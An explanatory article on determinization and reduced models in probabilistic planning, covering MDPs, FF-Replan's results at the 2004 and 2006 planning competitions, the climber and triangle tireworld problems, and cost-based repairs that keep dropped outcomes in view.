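# Determinization and reduced models in probabilistic planning: which outcomes planners ignore

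## How planners simplify uncertain problems

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, programs that work out a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal. Early planners, such as the one used by the research robot Shakey in the early 1970s, assumed that every action has one certain result. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, points out that this assumption was often good enough for a machine in a mostly controlled environment under human supervision. It was not good enough for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, because their engines could fail and ground that looked firm could turn out to be a sand pit.

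Planning that accounts for chance outcomes takes far more computation than planning that ignores them. Planners therefore often solve a simplified problem with some or all of the randomness removed, and replan when events depart from the plan. How well this works depends on which outcomes the simplification ignores and whether the planner can still recover by replanning when they occur.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

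The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a cost function C (some versions use rewards instead of costs). T(s,a,s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s,a) is the cost of taking a in s. The outcomes of a in s are the states s′ for which T(s,a,s′) is above zero. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state, not on how the agent reached it.

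A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is an MDP with a start state and one or more goal states, in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Because the outcomes of actions are random, the planner needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state it covers, rather than a fixed list of actions. Kolobov sets out the standard result that every SSP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, regardless of what happened before. The policy only has to cover the states that can be reached by following it from the start state, and Kolobov calls a policy that does so closed.

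The optimal policy comes from the Bellman equation:

V(s) = minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost of getting from s to a goal, and it is zero at the goal. For each action, the planner adds the action's cost to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, then chooses the action with the smallest total. Suppose the only available action costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and otherwise changes nothing. Then V = 1 + 0.25V, so V = 4/3, which is the average number of attempts the agent will need.

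One standard way to solve the equation, value iteration, starts from a guess at every state's value and recomputes the right-hand side for all states until the values converge. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, note that solution time is polynomial in the number of states. However, the number of states is often exponential in the number of variables that describe the problem. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, thirty give about a billion, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. Kolobov (2013) put the practical limit for algorithms that work state by state on the order of millions of states. Hardware has improved since then, but a computer a thousand times faster allows only about ten more variables if the algorithm has to visit every state.

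The strict definition of an SSP also excludes dead ends, the states from which no course of action leads to a goal, because it requires at least one policy that reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state. Kolobov objects that this excludes any catastrophe, such as a robot falling off an elevation, and defines wider classes of problem that allow such events. In one of these classes, dead ends exist but the agent can be sure of avoiding them from the start state. For dead ends that no policy can be sure of avoiding, Kolobov proposes either a finite or an infinite penalty for entering them.

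### Reduced models and determinization

A reduced model keeps the states, actions, costs and goals of an SSP and cuts down the outcomes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define it through sets. If θ(s,a) is the set of all outcomes of action a in state s, then the reduced model has an outcome set θ′(s,a) that is a subset of θ(s,a), for every state and action. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes must again add up to one, so the simplest procedure is to divide each by their sum:

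T′(s,a,s′) = T(s,a,s′) / Σ T(s,a,s″), where the sum runs over the outcomes s″ in θ′(s,a)

If an action has three outcomes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a reduced model omits the third, the other two probabilities rise to about 0.78 and 0.22 so that they still sum to 1. The model therefore makes the omitted outcome impossible and slightly overstates the probability of the others.

Ignoring some outcomes makes planning easier because the planner has fewer states to consider. If every action has three outcomes, a policy that acts ten times faces up to 59,049 different sequences of events. With two outcomes per action the figure is 1,024, and with one outcome it is 1. Determinization leaves one outcome per action by replacing each uncertain action with one or more actions whose result is certain. This produces a classical planning problem, for which a plain list of actions is a complete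 solution. Classical problems can still be hard in the worst case, but classical planners have very good heuristics, which let them reach the goal by searching a small part of the state space.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways of determinizing, using the planner that won the first probabilistic planning competition in 2004. One of them, single-outcome determinization, keeps one outcome of each action and ignores the rest. The planner's designer has to choose a rule for which outcome to keep. The obvious rule is to keep the most probable one, which gives most-likely-outcome determinization. If an action achieves its purpose one time in ten and otherwise does nothing, this rule keeps only the outcome in which nothing happens. The simplified problem may then have no solution, even though repeating the action would eventually work in the real one. Yoon and colleagues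 remark that for any such rule, one can easily design a problem on which the planner does badly.

All-outcomes determinization turns every outcome into a separate certain action. A coin toss becomes two actions, "toss heads" and "toss tails", and the planner uses whichever suits the plan. The model keeps every outcome, so it is not a reduced model under the subset definition above. However, the planner can choose results that are left to chance in the real problem, and it has no information about how likely they are. The finished plan accounts for only one outcome per step, just as a plan from a single-outcome model does. Yoon and colleagues state that the planner will select an action only if that action begins some plan with a non-zero probability of reaching the goal. This is a weak guarantee, because even a probability of one in a million satisfies it.

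### Replanning

A plan made in a simplified model is usually not closed in the real one. Sooner or later an omitted outcome occurs, and the agent stands in a state for which it has no action. Replanning means computing a new plan from there. Röger and Keller (2018), in *Planning and Optimization*, a set of university lecture slides, give the cycle in its plainest form:

1. Determinize the problem.
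2. Use a classical planner to find an action for the current state.
3. Execute the action.
4. Observe the state that results and make it the new start state.
5. Repeat until the agent reaches a goal.

Some planners save effort by following their current plan until an outcome differs from the one expected, and only then computing a new plan.

Most-likely-outcome determinization is enough for many problems. For the earlier action that works three times in four and otherwise changes nothing, it gives a cost of 1, while the true expected cost is 4/3. The agent still acts optimally, because after each failure it replans and tries again. Röger and Keller therefore recommend the method where actions simply succeed or fail, and also where the model's probabilities are unreliable, as in planning a robot's path over uncertain terrain.

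### The climber problem

A small example in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) shows how the method fails. The paper analyzes the problems on which planners of this kind do worse than planners that reason about probabilities. In the example, a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone below will certainly put the ladder back up. The person can also climb down without the ladder, at the risk of a fatal fall. The goal is to be on the ground and alive.

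In Thiébaux and Little's problem file, the narrative comment gives the risk of death as 50-50, but the code sets it at 0.4. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, which summarizes the 2007 analysis, also gives 40%. The difference matters a little because at exactly 50-50 no single outcome would be most likely.

Suppose every action costs 1. Calling for help and then using the ladder costs 2 and always works. Climbing down alone costs 1 and works with probability 0.6; otherwise the climber dies. If death has infinite cost, the expected cost of climbing alone in the Bellman equation is also infinite, so the climber calls for help. With a finite penalty D for death, climbing alone has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4D, so calling is still the better choice whenever D is greater than 2.5, the cost of two and a half actions.

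Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps the safe landing, which has probability 0.6, and deletes the fall. The simplified problem then has a one-action plan and a two-action plan, both certain to succeed, so a planner looking for the shortest plan chooses the one-action plan. All-outcomes determinization keeps the fall as a separate action, but no planner with this goal would pick it. The planner can instead pick "climb down alone and survive", which also has a cost of 1, so it produces the same risky plan.

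The 2007 analysis included a variant of all-outcomes determinization that solves this problem correctly. It gives each deterministic action a weight equal to the negative logarithm of its outcome's probability, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Surviving the unaided climb has a weight of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, while calling for help and using the ladder are certain and have a weight of zero.

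| Model | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling for help and using the ladder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, death infinitely costly | infinite | 2 | call |
| Full model, death costs D | 1 + 0.4D | 2 | call if D > 2.5 |
| Most-likely-outcome determinization | 1 | 2 | climb alone |
| All-outcomes determinization, equal costs | 1 | 2 | climb alone |
| All-outcomes determinization, logarithmic costs | 0.51 | 0 | call |

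The blog post adds that the logarithmic version is still suboptimal on many other problems, and one is easy to construct. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise kills the agent, while another succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing. Their logarithmic costs are 0.51 and 0.69, so the planner chooses the first, although repeating the second would eventually succeed with probability 1. The logarithmic cost depends only on how likely a deviation is, not on whether the agent can recover from it.

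In the climber problem, replanning cannot help after a fall, because the climber is dead and every action requires the climber to be alive. An agent that replans after each unexpected outcome gets down alive 60% of the time, the same as an agent that never replans.

### Dropped, missing and accepted outcomes

A planner can "ignore" a possible accident through different faults. In the climber problem, the original model included the fall, but the determinization dropped it. The information is still in the original model, and the planner could use it with more computation.

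An outcome may also be missing from the full model. In the climber file, help always comes and the ladder never slips. If a real ladder slipped, even a planner using the full model would have no action ready, and more computation would not produce one. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore distinguish incomplete models from reduced ones. Their work concerns harm that an agent could have avoided by using the full model.

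A planner can also weigh an outcome and accept it. With D set at 2, climbing down alone is the better choice even in the full model, because 1.8 is less than 2. The calculation includes the fall at its correct probability, so anyone who objects to the decision disagrees with the penalty, not with the simplification. An onlooker who sees a person lying at the foot of a wall can't tell which of these cases occurred without examining the model and the calculation.

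### What replanning needs

Replanning can correct a deviation only if the agent notices it, has time to plan, and still has a good way to continue. In the MDPs described so far, the agent always observes its current state, so it can detect deviations without extra effort. A robot with poor sensors may keep following a plan for several steps after a deviation has made the plan unsuitable.

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists limited processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as objections to replanning. Its example is a wheeled robot that drives, digs and takes measurements. Limited processing power makes each new plan slow to produce, and some states are dangerous places to stop and compute one. Lost opportunities are less severe than dead ends. A robot that has wasted its energy on a slippery slope may still be able to get home,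 but without the measurement it set out to take.

Even when all three conditions hold, the new plan comes from the same simplified model as the old one and can contain the same mistake. Jiménez, Coles and Smith observe that plans based only on each action's nominal effect (its intended result) are fragile in some domains, so the agent replans far too often. Röger and Keller warn that in the worst case replanning never ends. The paper *Safe-Planner* attributes much of this problem to all-outcomes determinization. A plan that relies on luck is often the shortest, so a planner that looks for short plans is likely to find another such plan each time it replans.

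## FF-Replan at the planning competitions of 2004 and 2006

FF-Replan made determinization popular. Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan entered it in the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition in 2004. Most other entrants used methods for solving MDPs, but FF-Replan discarded the probabilities before planning, and it won. Yoon and colleagues were themselves surprised. In their 2007 paper, they refer to the planner's "strawman nature" and hope that a better method will soon replace it.

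### How FF-Replan works

The competition described its problems in a language called PPDDL. An action in PPDDL has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, some of which occur only with a stated probability. FF-Replan converts this description into a deterministic one before the first move and never revises it. It also records which original action each deterministic action came from. From then on it runs a loop:

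1. Look up the current state in a table of states and actions, which is empty at the start.
2. If the table has an action for that state, take it.
3. If not, run the classical planner FF on the deterministic problem, with the current state as the starting point.
4. Step through FF's plan in the deterministic model, storing each state along the way with the action that the plan takes there.
5. Execute the first action under its original name, observe the real next state, and go back to the first step.

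The table saves a lot of computation because FF runs only when the agent reaches a state that no earlier plan included. If an action fails and changes nothing, the current state is already in the table, so the agent tries again without a new call. The agent also needs no new call if an unintended outcome puts it in a state that the plan would have passed through anyway.

FF-Replan also simplifies some goals. Several competition problems accept any tower of blocks that matches a pattern of colors, and classical planners have trouble with goals that allow so many alternatives. FF-Replan picks one acceptable tower arbitrarily, although that tower may be hard or even impossible to build. Some of its failures may therefore result from this choice rather than from ignoring outcomes.

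### What the two variants discard

The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 used most-likely-outcome determinization. With this method, FF finds no plan for the competition's air-travel problem, ztravel. According to the organizers' report, *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* (Younes, Littman, Weissman and colleagues, 2005), the action that completes boarding works one time in 20, and the action that completes debarking works one time in 30. Otherwise nothing happens. The organizers used these low probabilities to represent activities that take a random length of time. The most likely outcome of boarding is that the passenger keeps waiting, so nobody ever boards a plane in the determinized problem.

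All-outcomes determinization, which Yoon and colleagues adopted later, solves this problem easily. It makes successful boarding a separate action, which FF puts in the plan. When boarding fails, the state stays the same, so the agent repeats the action until it works, about 20 times on average.

As with the coin toss, however, FF can pick whichever outcome suits the plan, regardless of its probability, and can even make a plan that depends on failure. In the competition's version of Blocksworld, a standard problem about stacking blocks, a failed pick-up leaves the block on the table. Getting a block onto the table normally takes two actions, so a failed pick-up is a shortcut. Yoon and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts helped FF find plans faster. On two of the larger Blocksworld problems, the single-outcome variant never succeeded in 30 trials, while the all-outcomes variant succeeded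 in all 30. They attribute the failures to FF taking too long on the single-outcome versions. Relying on a failed pick-up does little harm here, because an agent that unexpectedly keeps hold of the block can put it down.

Ignoring probabilities does more harm when the useful outcome is rare. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) compares FF-Replan with planners that reason about probabilities, using learned rules about the effects of actions. FF-Replan did significantly worse. In one case it used a rule as a "tricky way" to put a ball on the table, although the attempt would often fail. Keeping only the most likely outcome did not solve the problem, since many rules had two or three outcomes of similar probability. The rules also sometimes split the result a person would expect into several outcomes that differed only in irrelevant details, such as whether an object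 was upright. Each outcome then had a low probability, even if the result as a whole was likely.

### The 2004 results

Seven teams entered ten planners in 2004. Each planner connected over the internet to a server that simulated the environment. When the planner sent an action, the server drew an outcome at random and returned the new state. A planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 trials of each problem, and its score depended mainly on how many trials reached the goal.

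Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes variant on the same problems after the competition, so its scores are unofficial. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 30 on seven of the twenty problems.

| Problem | FF-Replan, single-outcome | FF-Replan, all-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 15 blocks | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| ztravel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
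| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tire problem with dead ends | 7 | 7 | 16, leaving out a score affected by a server bug |
| Tire problem with roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In Fileworld, the agent must put 30 files into five folders, and it learns the right folder for a file only when it checks. The single-outcome variant scored 14, averaging 60 seconds per successful trial, and the all-outcomes variant scored 29, averaging 29 seconds. The difference in scores probably reflects speed rather than reliability, because each variant's successful trials add up to about 14 of the 15 minutes allowed, so time most likely ran out.

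The harm from ignoring outcomes is clearer in problems with dead ends. In Exploding Blocksworld, each block can explode once. An unexploded block explodes with probability 0.3 when the agent puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath, which may be the table. A planner that ignores explosions will unstack the blocks onto the table, as in ordinary Blocksworld. After seven of these moves, the table has only an 8% chance of surviving. The safe method is to keep putting a block down on another block that the goal does not need, and to use the first block only after it has exploded. Younes and colleagues calculate that the best plan for the competition problem succeeds 49% of the time, or about 15 times in 30. FF-Replan's results were three and five successes.

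The text of the FF-Replan paper reports that only the all-outcomes variant succeeded on this problem, but its results table lists three successes for the single-outcome variant. The figures here follow the table. Yoon and colleagues conclude from the other entrants' scores of zero that planners using probabilities could not yet solve the problem. The inference is weak because four of the six planners in the organizers' comparison did not attempt it. Many entrants skipped problems. Probapop, a planner that makes plans without observing their results, attempted only four of 24, as its developers report in *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011). FF-Replan was one of the two planners that attempted most of the problems.

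In the tire problem, each move causes a flat tire with probability 0.15, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. A planner that ignores flats takes the shortest route, which has nine moves and no spare tires. It succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, about 0.23, or seven times in 30. Both variants succeeded seven times. A planner from the University of Massachusetts recorded 30 successes, and the FF-Replan paper reproduces that figure without comment, but even the best possible policy succeeds only a little more than 57% of the time. The organizers traced the perfect score to a bug in the server, since fixed, that let planners execute actions whose preconditions did not hold. The fairer comparison is with mGPT, which uses heuristic search over the full MDP and succeeded 16 times.

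Towers of Hanoise is a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which the agent can move one or two disks at a time and may lose them permanently. Moving two at once is riskier before the largest disk is in place and safer afterwards. The best policy switches from single to double moves at that point and succeeds 62% of the time. Using double moves throughout takes the fewest steps but succeeds only 37% of the time, or about 11 trials in 30, which is what the all-outcomes variant scored. The single-outcome variant should have done about as well, since the most likely result of every move is success, but it scored zero. Yoon and colleagues give no specific reason for this.

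FF-Replan won overall because these problems made up a small part of the competition. Fourteen of the twenty problems came from Blocksworld and Boxworld, a delivery problem in which trucks sometimes drive to the wrong city. A dropped block or a lost truck costs time but never makes the goal impossible to reach. When the organizers ranked the planners on the other six problems, FF-Replan fell behind most of its rivals. (The Massachusetts planner came first in that ranking, with some help from the bug.)

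### The 2006 results

FF-Replan was not an official entrant in 2006, when Givan was one of the two organizers. The competition had nine domains, or types of problem, with 15 problems each and 30 trials per problem, for a total of 4,050 trials. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) includes FF-Replan in its charts but ranks only four other planners. FPG (Factored Policy Gradient) came first with 2,199 successful trials (54%), and FOALP came second with 34%.

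Yoon and colleagues later published results for both variants. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

| Domain | FF-Replan, single-outcome | FF-Replan, all-outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 77 | 86 | 100 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | 0 | 71 | 56 |
| Elevators | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Pitchcatch | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| Random | 73 | 100 | 65 |
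| Schedule | 0 | 51 | 54 |
| Tireworld | 69 | 82 | 91 |
| Zenoworld | 7 | 100 | 27 |

Every domain had the same number of trials, so averaging the domain success rates gives an overall rate of 77% for the all-outcomes variant and 41% for the single-outcome variant. The all-outcomes variant would have won easily. The single-outcome variant, which won in 2004, would have come second, well behind FPG.

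The rule for choosing outcomes explains at least part of this gap. Zenoworld resembles ztravel. The single-outcome variant's 7% there amounts to one problem in 15, and its successful trials took an average of one action, so that problem was close to trivial. Yoon and colleagues do not explain the zeros in Drive, Pitchcatch and Schedule. Perhaps the most likely outcomes left no path to the goal in those domains either.

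FF-Replan could have a high success rate and still produce long plans. In Blocksworld, its all-outcomes variant averaged 73 actions per successful trial, while FOALP solved every problem and averaged 37. In Pitchcatch, the variant averaged 588 actions and FPG averaged 20. This second comparison is less fair, because the averages include only successful trials and FF-Replan had more than twice as many as FPG.

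The scores in domains with dead ends also need qualification. Both variants did much better in Exploding Blocksworld than in 2004, but Yoon and colleagues found that the new problems were considerably easier because the planner had much less need to account for explosions. In Tireworld, many problems did not require a careful choice of route. On those that did, they write, FF-Replan seemed to have avoided flat tires by luck.

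### Why it won

Yoon and colleagues attributed FF-Replan's success to FF's speed and to the choice of problems, most of which did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The 2004 organizers had made several domains by adding random failures to deterministic problems, and they similarly concluded that this was not enough to make probabilities matter. Yoon and colleagues suggested that future organizers run a replanner on their problems in advance and choose some on which it does badly.

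Easy problems only partly explain these results. The all-outcomes variant beat every official entrant in Drive and Pitchcatch, even though both have dead ends. Yoon and colleagues think the main reason is that the problems were too large for the MDP planners. A planner that handles dead ends correctly gets no credit if it runs out of time before finding a policy. The competitions therefore showed that a fast planner with a poor model could beat the probabilistic planners of 2004 and 2006, but not that the ignored outcomes were unimportant.

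### Charging for unlikely outcomes

One way to improve on FF-Replan is to keep the classical planner but restore the probabilities as costs. Jiménez, Coles and Smith do this in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*. They use the logarithmic costs that solved the climber problem, where an outcome with probability p has cost −ln p. A successful pick-up in the 2006 Blocksworld has probability 0.75 and therefore cost 0.288. They chose logarithms because a plan's probability is the product of its outcomes' probabilities, and classical planners are better at minimizing sums.

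Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct route, which is one step that works with probability 0.75, or a longer route with two steps that each work with probability 0.9. If every step costs the same, the robot takes the direct route. With logarithmic costs, the direct route costs 0.288 and the longer one costs 0.211, so the robot takes the longer route, which has an 81% chance of going as planned.

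Suppose the example also includes a chute that drops the parcel into one of four bins, each with probability 0.25. If any bin will do, the chute always works. However, the deterministic model has four separate chute actions, each with a cost of −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The chute therefore looks by far the worst option, because each cost is based on the probability of a single outcome, not the total probability of all the outcomes that would serve equally well. Learned rules that split one expected result into several outcomes would cause the same mistake.

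Jiménez and colleagues tested the method on 2006 competition domains with the planner LPG. They compared two modes, one that searched for low-cost plans and one that accepted the first plan it found. The low-cost mode solved more problems in Blocksworld, Elevators and Exploding Blocksworld. In a domain called Tree, where the agent climbs from level to level with increasingly unreliable actions, the low-cost mode sometimes needed only a tenth as many actions. In Tireworld, neither mode consistently solved more problems. In Zeno Travel, the low-cost mode did worse because finding any plan was hard and searching for a better one used up the time. The test doesn't fully isolate the value of probabilities, because the low-cost mode also spent longer improving its plans, which might have helped even with a different measure of cost.

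A purely logarithmic cost has a further drawback. Actions that always work are free, so the planner has no reason to avoid long detours. Suárez-Hernández, Torras and Alenyà (2019), in *Practical Resolution Methods for MDPs in Robotics Exemplified with Disassembly Planning*, use a formula from earlier work by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that includes the ordinary cost C of the action as well:

C′ = αC − ln p

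The number α sets how heavily an ordinary step counts relative to risk. For the delivery robot with C = 1, the longer route has a cost of 0.211 + 2α and the direct route has a cost of 0.288 + α, so the robot switches to the direct route once α exceeds about 0.077.

Suárez-Hernández and colleagues applied this to a simulated robot that takes apart hard drives. The robot can hit a component with a hammer, which may free the screws and loosen the component but may also break the component or the hammer. The deterministic action in which the blow frees the screws, loosens the component and breaks the hammer has probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.00625. With α set at 1, its cost is 6.08, about the same as six steps that are certain to work, which makes the planner more likely to choose another method.

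The researchers ran 150 trials on five devices with hidden parts. The robot succeeded in 68% of trials with α at zero and in 55% with α at 1. Most-likely-outcome determinization also reached 55%, and all-outcomes determinization with equal costs reached 50%. The safest setting used slightly longer plans, about 22.5 steps against 19.8 with α at 1. On five simpler devices the advantage disappeared, and the robot succeeded in 65% of trials with both all-outcomes determinization and α at zero. The researchers had exaggerated the probability of breakages to make the problems hard, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but do not predict how often a real robot would succeed.

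Yoon and colleagues proposed a different repair called policy rollout. For each action available in the current state, the planner simulates the action with its true probabilities, then continues with FF-Replan until it reaches the goal or a time limit. It repeats this many times and compares the average results for each action. An explosion that determinization has removed from the plan can still occur in these simulations and count against the action that causes it. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 Exploding Blocksworld problems. They also proposed hindsight optimization, which fixes chance events in advance so that the planner can no longer choose them.

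### A smaller all-outcomes encoding

All-outcomes determinization can also produce too many actions for a classical planner to handle. Suppose a traveler learns which adjoining roads are open only on reaching a junction. Five roads give 2⁵, or 32, possible outcomes, and ten roads give 1,024. Each outcome needs its own deterministic action.

*A Polynomial All Outcome Determinization for Probabilistic Planning* (Keller and Eyerich, 2011) avoids this growth by splitting the action into a sequence of small ones. The first moves the traveler, the next settles whether the first road is open, and so on for each road. An extra variable records which part comes next and blocks all other actions until the sequence ends. The whole sequence has the same cost as the original action. Each of the ten roads now needs roughly two small actions, one for "open" and one for "blocked", so the total grows in proportion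 to the number of roads.

Keller and Eyerich tried this on the Canadian Traveler's Problem, a route-planning problem of exactly this kind.

| Places on the map | Original actions | Deterministic actions, usual encoding | Deterministic actions, split encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 6,008 | 1,122 |
| 50 | 278 | 29,744 | 3,550 |
| 100 | 568 | 55,160 | 7,348 |

The split actions are also simpler, with an average of 3.7 effects each, compared with 22 to 25 in the usual encoding. The encoding makes the deterministic problem smaller but keeps the optimism of the all-outcomes approach, so a planner using it can still assume that every road it wants to take will be open.

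### JaxPlan and GurobiPlan

In 2011 the competition replaced PPDDL with RDDL, a language that can describe many random events happening at once, including events the agent does not cause. In a wildfire problem, for example, every patch of forest may or may not catch fire at each step. The number of combined outcomes has no fixed limit, and FF-Replan cannot easily represent them. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) therefore left FF-Replan out of their comparison in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* and introduced two new baselines that replan after every step.

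GurobiPlan replaces each random quantity with its average and solves the resulting problem with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. This differs from both of FF-Replan's determinizations. An event with probability 0.3 becomes the number 0.3, so GurobiPlan plans for a fire that has three-tenths spread to the next patch, although the patch either burns or doesn't.

JaxPlan keeps the random events and samples them. It converts the model into a smooth mathematical function, calculates how a small change to each action would affect the total reward, and gradually improves the whole sequence of actions. The planned sequence cannot branch depending on what happens, so the agent can respond to events only because JaxPlan makes a new plan at the next step.

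Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the planners on 155 problems from 19 domains. On the problems from the 2011 and 2014 competitions, they compared the planners with PROST, which won both competitions by searching through sampled futures. A score of 1 matches the best result among the compared planners, and a score of 0 is no better than acting at random or doing nothing. The table shows scores for five of the twelve domains from those two competitions, with five seconds of computation per decision.

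| Domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Crossing Traffic | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Academic Advising | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Wildfire | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Both baselines did much worse than PROST in the first three domains, all of which have dead ends. Navigation's designers built it to trap planners that rely on the most likely outcome. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest a different weakness in JaxPlan, whose samples may all miss an unlikely step toward a dead end even when many such steps together make the dead end probable. JaxPlan did best in Wildfire, where many separate events happen at once and a short-sighted plan often works well. GurobiPlan led in Academic Advising, where a student has to work backwards from a desired course through its prerequisites.

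PROST relies partly on determinization. It first estimates how good each action is using a single-outcome model, then refines those estimates by sampling. An outcome missing from the first estimate can therefore still affect the decision.

The 2023 competition added continuous quantities, such as speed or water level. Its winner, DiSProD, beat versions of JaxPlan that did not replan. When Gimelfarb and colleagues ran JaxPlan with replanning on seven domains from that competition, it matched or beat DiSProD in all of them at five seconds per decision. However, they tuned JaxPlan for up to ten hours on each problem at that time limit, while DiSProD kept its competition settings apart from the time limit. In four of the seven domains, JaxPlan's lead was 0.05 or less, which tuning might explain.

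## The triangle tireworld and the limits of replanning

In the 2004 and 2006 competitions, FF-Replan could lose heavily on the few problems with dead ends and still finish ahead overall. Little and Thiebaux designed the triangle tireworld, a problem where a planner that ignores accidents cannot offset its losses with good scores elsewhere. A car has to drive from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Any move may cause a flat tire, and the car cannot move with a flat. The driver can always repair a flat at the locations that have a spare, but anywhere else a flat is a dead end.

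### The short road and the safe road

The direct road runs along one side of the triangle and has no spare tires, while the road around the other two sides is twice as long but has a spare at every stop.

Let p be the probability of a flat on each move, and let n be the number of moves on the short road that end at a stop without a spare. The car gets through only if none of those n moves causes a flat, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On the long road it succeeds whatever p is, but it takes longer. If the long road has m moves and each repair takes one action, the trip takes m + p(m − 1) actions on average. A flat on arrival does no harm, so the last move is not counted in n or in the m − 1 moves that may need a repair.

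In *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*, Trevizan and Veloso use a version with p = 0.5 and number the maps by size. In problem k, the short road has 2k moves, 2k − 1 of them unprotected.

| Problem | Moves on the short road | Chance of arriving by the short road | Moves on the long road | Average actions on the long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 11.5 |
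| 3 | 6 | 3.1% | 12 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2% | 20 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0002% | 40 | 59.5 |

The formula for the long road gives costs of 23.5, 29.5, 35.5 and 41.5 on problems 4 to 7. The networks in *ASNets* (2019), a paper on planning with neural networks, averaged 23.4, 28.9, 34.9 and 40.8, so they had probably learned to take the long road.

Trevizan and Veloso point out that exactly one policy reaches the goal with certainty and that every other policy succeeds at most half the time. Replanning doesn't help on the short road, because the agent has no reason to replan until the car gets a flat, and by then no action is available.

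### Probabilistically interesting problems

Little and Thiebaux also defined the general class of problems on which determinization does harm. They call a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that determinizes it loses crucial information and does worse than one that reasons about probabilities. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* restates their necessary and sufficient conditions in slightly different words:

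1. There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
2. Where two paths diverge, the agent has a choice: in some state, two available actions lead onto one of the paths with different probabilities.
3. There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. A dead end is avoidable if, in some state, one action leads to it with a higher probability than another action does. Avoiding it is non-trivial if that state lies on a path from the start to the goal and the agent still has some chance of reaching the goal after either action.

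The post gives a counterexample for each way a problem can fail these conditions. If there is only one path, any planner that finds a path finds that one. A car that must cross a weak bridge will cross it whether or not the planner has counted the risk of collapse. If luck alone decides between two paths, as when the weather determines where a ferry lands, a better planner has no decision to improve. (A problem that offers a real choice of paths must have more than one, so the second condition already implies the first.)

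The remaining counterexamples concern dead ends. The 2004 Blocksworld problems have none, because the worst that can happen is a dropped block. In other problems the dead ends are unavoidable. If every road out of a town has the same 10% risk of a fatal landslide, a planner that accounts for the risk does no better than one that ignores it. Dead ends can also be trivially avoidable, like a road that always ends in the sea. No plan that reaches the goal uses that road, so a planner avoids it even without information about probabilities.

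The climber problem and the triangle tireworld both meet all three conditions. At the first junction in the tireworld, both roads may lead to the goal, but only one risks stranding the car.

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) use "unavoidable" differently. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, they write that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited, and they study problems in which even the best policy may fail. The 2004 tire problem is one of these, but it is still probabilistically interesting because the planner can choose a safer route than the shortest one.

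The definition also leaves out cases where the only harm is extra cost. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, simulated a race car that must reach the finish line in as few moves as possible. When the driver changes speed or direction, the car may slip and keep its old velocity or accelerate in a slightly wrong direction. On three tracks of increasing size, the best single-outcome determinization had costs 9%, 28% and 49% higher than the optimal policy. All-outcomes determinization had costs 127%, 119% and 103% higher. Its planner could, for example, never accelerate and rely on a rare error to push the car in the desired direction each time.

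### Two ways to determinize the tireworld

The tireworld has only two single-outcome determinizations, one in which flats never happen and one in which every move causes a flat. Pineda and Zilberstein tried both on ten maps of increasing size, with up to 50 trials per map and a limit of 20 minutes. They solved each simplified problem optimally with LAO*, a heuristic search algorithm. The table gives the number of trials in which the car reached the goal.

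| Outcome kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 (each) | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tire | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 28 |
| No flat tire | 30 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

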